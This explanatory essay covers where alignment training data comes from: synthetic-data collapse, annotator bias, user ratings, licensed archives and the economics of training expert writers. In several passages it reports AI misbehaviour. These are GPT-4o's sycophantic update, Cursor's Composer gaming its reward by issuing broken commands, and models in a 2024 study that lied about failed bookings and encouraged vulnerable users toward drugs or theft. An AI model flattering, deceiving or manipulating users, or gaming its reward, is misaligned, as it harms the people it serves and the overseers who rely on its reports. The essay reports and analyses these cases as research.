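Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers add new data to old data and seldom discard the old. They trained sequences of small language models on short stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made later models worse, but adding the output to the existing stories kept error steady or reduced it.

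They also proved this for a simple linear model. When new data replaces old, every generation adds a similar amount of error. When data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, so the added errors shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first. Variety can still be lost when average error stays low, though. In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data preserved broad differences such as gender, but details such as glasses tended to disappear.

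Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a bleaker conclusion that people often repeat, which is that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse. Their definition is that adding more data eventually stops improving the model. In their simplest case, the error is approximately:

error = σ² × d / n + p² × c²

The first part is ordinary error, which depends on the noise in the data (σ²) and the number of quantities to learn (d), and shrinks as the number of examples (n) grows. The second part depends on the synthetic share (p) and how far the synthetic data departs from the real pattern (c²), and does not shrink as examples are added. At a 1% share the second part is 0.0001 × c², while at 40% it is 0.16 × c², or 1,600 times larger. A 1% share therefore meets the definition of collapse but does very little damage unless the dataset is enormous or the synthetic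 data is very bad.

The effect of synthetic text depends on its kind as well as its amount. In one language experiment, adding synthetic stories slowed a small model's improvement as its dataset grew. The researchers expected a plateau later on, but the experiment was less conclusive than their theory. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no such deterioration when models trained once on a mixture of natural text and text that another model had rephrased. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch did raise the error, especially in small datasets.

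*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined the separate skills of a Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic answers to school mathematics problems. The model improved at the skills it was already good at and got worse at its weak ones, a change that an average score could hide. A writing model might similarly become better at cover letters and worse at satire.

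*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations in which a filter kept the synthetic examples closest to its own limited reference sample. Rare groups shrank even when the original data remained in the mixture, and in one test a measure of spread fell from about 2.0 to 0.24. Accumulating data without the filter kept that spread almost unchanged. A model judge that gives higher scores to smooth, familiar prose could similarly reduce the variety in a collection of essays, though the simulations did not use text.

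### Which experiments resemble alignment training

Replacing all human data is the least realistic test, because developers keep old data and usually filter new data. Lambert writes that model collapse mostly happens when a model trains on its own unfiltered, repetitive output, and that mixing in human data and using several models largely avoids it. Adding machine-made data to the old data is closer to normal practice, but most of these experiments used models thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot and trained them on plain text rather than preferences.

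The experiments also provide less evidence about the loss of human writing than their terminology suggests. In the language experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Dohmatob and colleagues, larger models wrote the "real" stories, so the comparison was between a stronger model's text and a weaker model's text rather than between human and machine writing.

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) gradually replaced human examples with machine-written ones in eight datasets for fact-checking and answering questions about a text. On most of them, replacing up to 90% made little difference to performance, but replacing the last 10% caused a sharp drop. Including as few as 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

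The value of those human examples varied widely by dataset. Adding 200 of them helped as much as adding about 17,000 synthetic examples on one dataset, but only as much as adding about 240 on another. Ashok and May cite earlier work in which synthetic data was less useful for more subjective tasks. If that holds for prose, the safe share of synthetic data could be well below 90%.

The closest experiment on preferences is in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), which combined human comparisons with ones made by a model. Accuracy stayed high at every mixture tested and rose slightly overall. But this was accuracy on RewardBench, which puts much of its weight on questions with fairly clear answers.

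### The case for filtered synthetic data

Training on filtered synthetic data often makes models better. Nvidia used it for almost all of Nemotron-4's post-training data, and Anthropic reduced misbehaviour by training on machine-written stories and advice conversations. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting good synthetic examples can prevent collapse. Selection adds information the generating model did not have, such as whether a program runs or which of 20 drafts a person prefers.

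Researchers can also expand a small set of human judgements automatically. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 human comparisons and made small random changes to the numbers that represent each answer inside a language model, keeping each pair's original label. Reward models trained on the enlarged set did better than those trained on extra answers written and judged by a language model, and producing the data was 18 times faster. Their theory requires the original preference to be large compared with the random changes, so the method suits clear choices better than close ones.

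These successes depend on knowing which judgements are trustworthy. If an annotator copied some of the first 1,000 labels, the same method would multiply the copied opinions along with the honest ones. A developer that keeps 10% human data, as Ashok and May's results would suggest, gets less protection than it expects if part of that 10% came from a chatbot. A filter for prose is usually a reward model or a model judge, which may share the faults it is supposed to remove.

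No published experiment appears to have trained a frontier model on expert data covertly contaminated with machine output. Researchers have flipped labels at random, mixed in synthetic data openly and simulated copying to see whether they could detect it. To test covert contamination, they could take comparisons that editors had made under supervision, replace known shares of them with one chatbot's choices, and train otherwise identical models on each version. Other editors would then judge the models' prose. Training another model on a version with the same number of random errors would show how much of the damage came from the errors being shared rather than random. Large developers have the data and computing power for this, but would have little reason to publish an unflattering result.

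### Sameness that begins with honest annotators

People themselves favour familiar text, so removing every copied judgement would not necessarily make models' writing more varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They used models that had only been pre-trained to measure how probable each answer was in 6,874 pairs that annotators had rated as equally correct. Annotators tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimated weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with another.

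Some of that preference may be justified, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. But even a modest bias can have a large effect after reinforcement learning. *Verbalized Sampling* derives the result for answers of equal quality:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. Suppose the earlier model told one joke 60% of the time and an equally good one 40% of the time. If α is twice β, then γ is 3 and the first joke's share rises to 77%. If α is ten times β, its share rises to 99%.

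The annotators' taste is only one possible cause of the lost variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the loss to the penalty itself, which it says gives too much weight to majority opinions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which some models lost most of their variety while imitating demonstrations and others lost most of theirs during preference training. It adds that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match.

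Models also keep some of the variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer at a time.

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and contamination by synthetic text as possible explanations, but tested neither.

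Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction. Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined answers to the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, and found that 90% compared time to a river.

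Neither study included a matched group of people for comparison. People might also choose rivers often, so the results show that models repeat themselves but not how much more than human writers do.

### When people start to write like models

People who write with a model's help also produce more similar work. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites two experiments from 2024. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI assistance raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. In Padmakumar and He's, people who wrote essays with InstructGPT produced less varied content.

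Both results concern people writing with a model available, so they do not establish that people keep the style when they write alone or that their taste as readers changes. But if years of reading and editing machine prose do change an annotator's taste, the effect on a reward model could be the same as that of secret copying. In the example of answers A and B, honest annotators whose preference for A fell from 70% to 60% would produce the same data as a group in which a third of judgements were copied.

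Checks for cheating would not catch this, because annotators would be answering honestly and would make the same choices under supervision as at home. The reward model would still predict customers' preferences accurately if their tastes had changed in the same way. But if the developer had hired editors to notice faults that customers overlook, the reward model would be wrong, because the editors would be gradually losing that skill.

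## What happens when users and archives supply the signal

A developer that doubts its annotators can turn to users, millions of whom can rate chatbots' answers for free, or to publishers and newsrooms, which hold decades of edited text. User ratings show what pleases people in the moment, and models trained on them have learned to flatter. Archives contain the work of skilled writers and editors but seldom record why anyone changed a sentence.

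### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to gain approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

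OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a simple example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal, and the flattering answer scores 2 points more on user ratings. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours flattery when:

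2w > 1 − w

This happens once w exceeds a third. At 20% the honest answer wins by 0.4 points, and at 40% it loses by 0.2.

How much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no test of the same update without the thumbs data. It wrote in an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it already used such ratings to teach its models but had focused too much this time on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the update to be the first to use thumbs data as an additional reward, and he considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

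Before the launch, some expert testers said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it on the basis of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The company has since promised to let such doubts block a launch even when user tests look good.

Here, skilled testers noticed something that users' approval had hidden. But they were worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also did not say how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

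### What a quick rating measures

Few users rate the answers they receive. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to an answer. People often used the hearts to end a conversation warmly. The hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a reward model trained on them learns mostly about those kinds of conversation.

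Users are the best judges of whether an answer suits their needs, but they often can't tell whether it is true, which may be why they asked. They also rate answers before seeing the results. Someone who asks whether a short story is ready to submit to a magazine may give a thumbs-up to "yes", then get a rejection two months later. Few people would go back to change the rating. An editor could have spotted the story's weak ending at once. A thumbs-up also doesn't record what the user would have preferred, since there is usually no second answer to compare.

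Han and colleagues tested the effect of training on such reactions. They built a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with existing ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% when the new reward model had a low weight and by 28% when it had a higher one. If the starting rate was 0.1%, the larger rise would be 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

Training for hearts made the model more "bubbly" in general and lowered its helpfulness and safety scores. When hearts were given too much weight, the model could also end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to being refused.

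The same reward model was more useful for checking models than for training them, since a measure can become less reliable once a developer trains a model to raise it. Across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts from users.

### How developers use behaviour in 2026

Meta has relied mainly on annotators even for a product meant to keep people chatting. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users supplied the conversations, and trained annotators ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Meta used these rankings as the main reward signal because users' behaviour was too noisy. It could also remove pairs of replies that differed greatly in length or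 number of emojis, so that the reward model did not simply learn to give higher scores for length or emojis.

Nie and colleagues kept two of the user signals they tried: whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. They used these only to select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests. That suggests annotators can predict what users will enjoy, but it does not show that the conversations benefited users.

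User behaviour is more informative when people put an answer to use. Keeping code, for example, is a more considered judgement than clicking thumbs up or down, because the code has to work. The coding tool Cursor retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In a test of this method, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

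Composer still learned to exploit its reward system. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards.

The closest equivalent in prose would be the edits users make to a model's draft before they send it. Those edits would resemble the corrections by trained writers that improved machine prose in earlier experiments. But most users are not trained writers, and many would fix only the embarrassing parts.

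### Users who are easy to exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports worse behavior than flattery. The researchers trained small models on ratings like thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

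In another setting, simulated users sought advice about temptations such as drugs or theft. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement to give in. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

This can happen even when the large majority of users are sensible, because a model can treat people differently. Suppose 98 users give 1 point for good advice and nothing for harmful encouragement, while two others do the reverse. A model that advises everyone well averages 0.98 points, but one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it rewards averages 1.00, so training favours the model that harms two people.

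The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful advice, even when up to 75% of the training data was safety data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task it stopped the model from lying and not from steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change.

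Williams and colleagues argue that annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022. The experiment can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, and the researchers gave the susceptible users traits such as gullibility, though other cues worked as well.

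### Public voting

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models, avoids some of these problems by having visitors compare two answers without knowing which company's model wrote each one. A visitor enters a request and votes for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

However, these users lean towards software developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), and are not a cross-section of the public. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer, so a high score is weak evidence of literary taste.

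Companies could also choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that margin is the usual 95% range, a company that entered 27 identical models and published the best result would gain about 21 points on average without improving the model.

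Training on the site's data raised performance on similar questions. A model's win rate against a rival rose from 23.5% with none of this data to 49.9% when the data made up 70% of the training mixture, with a language model judging in place of the site's voters. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model too rarely, but they disclosed this.

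### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Books and articles contain far more skilled work than a thumbs-up rating, and the best-known payment to their authors came from a lawsuit. On 20 July 2026 a federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement covered 482,460 works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that claims were filed for 440,490 of them, an unusually high rate of 91.3%.

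The Anthropic copyright settlement pays about $3,000 per work. Its official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, announced a first instalment of about 70% for the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) puts that instalment at $2,203.56 per work. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the default for trade and university press books is an equal split between author and publisher, so many authors will receive about $1,100 now and a little over $1,500 in total.

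The settlement covers Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the books, up to 25 August 2025, so the payment is not a market price for training data. Authors can still sue over later conduct or over the models' output. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the books as material used to train Claude. But Anthropic has stated that the files from the two pirate libraries were not in the training data of any model it has released commercially.

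An earlier ruling in the case also limits what authors can charge. The judge found that training on copyrighted books was legal but downloading them from pirate sites was not. By that reasoning, a developer that buys a book may owe its author nothing more for training on it. Dozens of similar suits continue, and other courts may disagree.

Publishers would rather agree on terms beforehand. According to Schultz (2025), in *Publishing Insider*, a standard called Really Simple Licensing lets them add machine-readable licence and royalty terms to the file that sets a website's rules for automated visitors. The standard makes it easier to ask for payment but does not by itself oblige a developer to pay.

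### What finished text leaves out

Developers who license published text get demonstrations without the judgements behind them. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works can teach a model to imitate the author's style, but developers also need to know what a good writer would reject. If an editor cuts "The decision shocked residents" from a news story, a model cannot learn from the published version that the sentence was a mistake.

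If a developer also has the draft, it can pair the text before and after editing, but it still doesn't know whether the editor cut the phrase because the reporter had spoken to no residents, because it was a cliché, or because the page was full. The need to speak to residents applies to almost any news story, while the lack of space applies only to that day's page. A note in the margin might explain the cut, but editors often explain their cuts aloud or not at all.

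Archives also lack judgements of a new model's mistakes, which can differ from a human writer's and change with the next release. A reporter's draft may bury the main point or lack a source, while a chatbot's may be orderly and grammatical but full of stock phrases. Developers can compare an old article with a new model's attempt at the same task, as Meta did with academic papers, but someone still has to judge which differences matter.

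### A thousand dollars for a reporter's notes

Some buyers now want the drafts and notes themselves. In *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes* (Columbia Journalism Review, October 2026), the journalist Jules Roscoe describes an offer from Handshake, a job site that also recruits annotators. Handshake wanted everything behind a single story, including the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, drafts, editor's markup and any later correction. Handshake called this progression "the single most useful thing a newsroom holds for us".

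Handshake offered $1,000 for each set of at least 50 documents, or at most $20 per document. The article also mentions an advert offering a journalist up to $110 an hour to evaluate AI-written news. At that top rate, $1,000 would pay for about nine hours of work. A reported story can take weeks, so Handshake's price is low unless a newsroom has already paid for the work. Roscoe saw no ethical reason to accept but agreed to a meeting out of curiosity.

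Handshake said it wanted the documents to test how well AI handles professional work, so they might never serve as training data. The sale would also affect the sources quoted in interview transcripts, who agreed to talk to a reporter, sometimes in confidence. A newspaper may also own the drafts.

Companies that close have fewer such worries. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* relays a Forbes report that defunct start-ups are selling their emails and workplace chats for AI training. One of them, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of jokes, emails and task records, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*. Such records show how people coordinate their work, but probably contain little careful editing of prose.

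### How they compare with paid annotation

| | User ratings | Published text | Drafts and notes | Paid annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing per rating | The price of a copy or licence, plus legal risk | $1,000 per story in Handshake's offer | From $1 to over $10 per comparison |
| Skill | Mostly untrained, but users know their own needs | Often high, though only the result is visible | Often high, with changes visible | Depends on whom the vendor hires |
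| Freshness | Can cover the latest model within hours | Fixed at publication | Fixed when the work ends | Can cover the latest model |
| Whom it represents | The few users who react | Writers whom someone published | People willing and allowed to sell | Whomever the vendor recruits |
| Main way to game it | The model flatters or manipulates users | Little scope in text from before ChatGPT | Sellers invent documents | Annotators secretly use a model |

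Old archives have a clear advantage because nobody could have used ChatGPT to write or edit a text before November 2022. Vendors that pay by the set for recent working papers lose that protection. A seller with one real article could ask a chatbot for 49 plausible notes and drafts, and the buyer would then train or test a model on an editing process that never happened.

User ratings would improve if developers asked a random sample of users to judge an answer a month after receiving it. This would include people who never click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and give them time to find out whether the advice worked. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was revising its methods to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Developers still couldn't learn from a delayed rating what was wrong with a paragraph or how to fix it, so those that want better prose would need someone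 who can explain both.

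## What economic theory says about the renewal of expertise

People who can explain what is wrong with a paragraph often learned to do so in junior jobs, where an editor corrected their work. If AI takes over the tasks in those jobs, fewer people will learn this skill, and AI developers could eventually run short of good judges of writing. Economists have recently built several mathematical models of this problem. None is specifically about writers, and the models can only identify conditions that would produce a shortage, not establish that one is coming.

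### How junior work pays for training

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes entry-level tasks as the curriculum through which workers acquire skill. A trainee reporter who turns press releases into news stories produces usable copy for the newspaper and learns from the editor's corrections what to cut and what to question.

This bargain helps with a problem that the economist Gary Becker identified. An employer that pays to teach a general skill may lose its money when a rival hires the trained worker. In *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review and so recover the cost of training before the lawyer leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm still pays for the training but gets much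 less back.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a single senior and a single junior. The junior cannot pay for training in advance and cannot credibly promise to pay later (Kellogg Insight, *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, 2026). The junior therefore works in exchange for training, and the senior spreads out the teaching to get more work. AI makes the most basic work worthless in this exchange, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. Training is certain to remain at least as profitable as before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a beginner just skilled enough to outperform AI.

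A simplified calculation shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior works unpaid, can leave at any time, and values income a year away at a discount rate of r. Training lasts T years, and a fully trained person's output is 1. To stop the junior leaving at time t, the senior must keep the junior's output at or below:

output at time t = exp(−r × (T − t))

If the senior teaches as fast as this allows, the discounted value of the junior's work is T × exp(−rT), where T is the length of training and r is the discount rate. This value is highest when T = 1/r, so the junior starts at 1/e, or 37%, of full output. At a discount rate of 10%, training lasts ten years.

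If AI can do only what a beginner does, 37% of full output, this arrangement doesn't change. If AI reaches 50%, the junior has to start at that level, training shortens to about seven years and the senior's gain falls by 6%. At 80%, training lasts just over two years and the gain falls by half, so it may no longer cover the cost of taking someone on. The danger therefore grows slowly at first and then quickly, unless AI also raises what the expert can do. Nobody appears to have measured the ratio of AI output to expert output for editors.

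### Fewer places with the best teachers

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy and finds that training can deteriorate even if every junior has a job. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice learns by working beside an expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices have no savings, and they cannot borrow against future earnings because a lender can neither verify nor repossess skills that people can't write down. They can accept low pay, or even none, in return for a good teacher, but they cannot pay to be trained.

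Each active expert trains more than one novice, so the best experts' skills spread and output grows. When AI takes over more junior tasks, each expert needs fewer novices. Novices who lose a place with a top expert find one with a weaker expert, learn less, and later become weaker teachers. In publishing, a demanding magazine editor might take two trainees instead of three, and the third might join a website where nobody edits carefully, which would leave employment figures unchanged.

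In the long run, output in Ide's model grows each period by a factor of:

growth factor = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common. In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Growth falls from 30% to 10% per period, and a period seems to represent about ten years. Output jumps by 68% when employers adopt the technology, but three periods later it is slightly lower than it would have been without automation. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to the future.

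The result reverses if AI saves experts so much time that they take on more projects and, in total, more novices. New kinds of junior work would also help. In an extension of the model, automating tasks that teach nothing doesn't harm learning. For writers, automating interview transcription probably matters much less than automating first drafts.

Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits displacement better, since employment has weakened among young workers in exposed occupations. But he acknowledges nobody has tracked which teachers the displaced juniors end up with. The best support for his mechanism comes from other settings. At one large company, for example, young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

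### When people stop working things out

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) study shared knowledge rather than apprenticeship. They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of one person's situation. Someone who works out how to write a particular grant application also learns something about persuasion, and others benefit if that lesson spreads. If AI supplies good advice about the application, the writer has less reason to work it out, and the general lesson never reaches anyone else.

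General knowledge also goes out of date, so people have to keep adding to it. In the model, the stock changes as follows:

1 / new stock = 1 / (old stock + contributions) + rate of change

If the stock and the contributions are both 1 and the rate of change is 0.5, the stock stays at 1. If contributions halve permanently, it settles at about 0.78, so a fall in effort alone does limited damage. The stock collapses only if people with less general knowledge also get less out of learning and so make even less effort.

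In the basic version of the model, this spiral can trap knowledge at zero only if a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4%. In that case, once AI advice is accurate enough, knowledge collapses to zero whatever its starting level. If effort is less responsive, better AI still reduces general knowledge but doesn't trap it at zero.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this responsiveness. The result also depends on two strong assumptions, that AI adds no general knowledge of its own and that advice about a particular case is useless without general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some general knowledge, the low point is above zero. Their paper is therefore better read as a description of how a collapse could happen than as a forecast.

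### A shrinking profession that still looks healthy

A simple example with invented numbers shows how slowly a shortage could appear. Suppose a country has 100,000 skilled writers. Each year 4% of them leave and 4,000 new ones join, so the total is steady. Then AI removes most junior jobs, and only 1,000 join each year. After t years the number of writers is:

25,000 + 75,000 × 0.96^t

The table also shows how many have at least ten years' experience, assuming people leave at the same rate at every stage of their careers.

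| Years after entry falls | All skilled writers | With at least ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 66,000 |
| 10 | 75,000 | 66,000 |
| 20 | 58,000 | 50,000 |
| 30 | 47,000 | 39,000 |

Entry falls by 75% at once, but the number of experienced writers does not fall for ten years, because everyone who reaches ten years' experience in that time joined before the drop. A developer looking for senior editors would see no shortage during those years. Even if entry returned to 4,000 in year ten, there would be only 50,000 experienced writers in year 20.

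Real turnover may be faster. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects annual openings equal to about 8% of writers' jobs, mostly to replace people who leave. If 8% left each year, with the same proportional fall in entry, the total would reach 58,000 in ten years instead of twenty. However, some people who leave writing jobs could still work as annotators.

### Who would pay for the next generation

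AI developers benefit from skills that newspapers, studios and publishers paid to teach. When a newspaper stops training reporters, it considers the wages it saves but not the loss to companies that might have hired them later. Economists call this kind of loss an externality.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to train an editor whose skill will eventually be worth $10,000 to each of ten buyers. The training is worth $100,000 in total, but no single buyer would spend $50,000 to gain $10,000. AI developers are in this position, since an editor trained at one company's expense can work for its rivals through the same data vendor.

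In principle, the trainee could solve the problem by accepting low pay now in return for higher earnings later. Afrouzi and colleagues note that Garicano and Rayo's model has no externality, because only the senior and the junior gain or lose. In Ide's model, the solution fails because novices cannot borrow and the best experts' trainees already work for nothing. Afrouzi and colleagues say it fails because one junior's pay cut is too small to change an employer's decision about automation.

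One economic model has two possible long-run outcomes when on-the-job learning is important enough. In the first, employers leave many tasks to juniors, who become skilled managers and create new tasks, and cheaper AI makes everyone better off. In the second, employers automate most junior work, and cheaper AI reduces learning further. Profits are about the same in both, so employers have little reason to move from the worse outcome to the better one.

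### What happened to Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, is the best-known case of people contributing less to a shared resource after ChatGPT appeared. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared it with similar sites that ChatGPT should not have affected. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* puts the documented decline at 25%. An earlier version of the 2024 study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated a 16% decline and suggested that ChatGPT replaced the site more fully for programming languages on which it had more training data.

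PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that monthly questions on the site fell from 17,938 in December 2024 to 1,442 in July 2026, 99.3% below the March 2014 peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* reports that the decline began around 2014, so AI did not cause all of it.

At first, the site mostly lost repetitive questions. In a study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Sharma and Li found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,670 a month. That gain cannot have lasted, because by July 2026 the site was receiving fewer questions than that in total each month.

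Stack Overflow shows that a resource that helps train AI can disappear within a few years once each user has a private substitute. This supports Acemoglu and colleagues' account of sharing, but it is little evidence about apprenticeship, because the people who answered questions were volunteers and fewer posts do not mean that programmers know less. Developers can also replace some of the lost answers by running code to see whether it works, but an essay cannot be tested this way.

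### Replies to the argument

Economists would normally expect scarcity to raise pay and attract new writers, but that assumes pay rises early enough and people can afford to train. In the invented example, employers would see no shortage of experienced writers for ten years, and someone who joined in year 10 would not be experienced until year 20. A far-sighted person could start sooner, but would have to accept years of low pay in the hope of later work from an industry that sometimes ends projects within days. Higher pay would also have to reach good writers specifically, but vendors now hire many writers as generalists.

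A different reply is that alignment training may need only a few thousand good writers. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors, and Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a useful reward model on 1,000 edited paragraphs. Even the 25,000 writers who would eventually remain in the example could meet that need many times over. This argument is hard to rebut for the next decade or two, and it makes a shortage of writers unlikely. But it assumes that quality holds up as numbers fall. If one writer in 100 has exceptional judgement, 100,000 writers include 1,000 such people, while 25,000 include only 250. The loss will be smaller if mostly weaker writers leave, but it could be larger if the best teachers take fewer trainees, as in Ide's model.

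Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out overlapping generations and differences in people's preferences. Both matter for writing, because many people write fiction or blogs for pleasure and older writers often help younger ones for free. Such unpaid writing and help could preserve a good deal of skill if unpaid writers get criticism as useful as a paid editor's. This would work better for fiction than for insurance leaflets, because few people write leaflets for pleasure.

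Annotators may learn from the work itself, since someone who compares hundreds of answers and explains what is wrong with them could become a sharper reader. But this depends on useful feedback and enough time on one kind of work, and annotators often report having neither. People may also learn less from practice when they rely on AI. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired less skill.

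Existing skills may weaken too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before AI assistance was introduced, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI. The result may not apply to editors, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the study is a reason to doubt that working alongside AI always maintains a skill.

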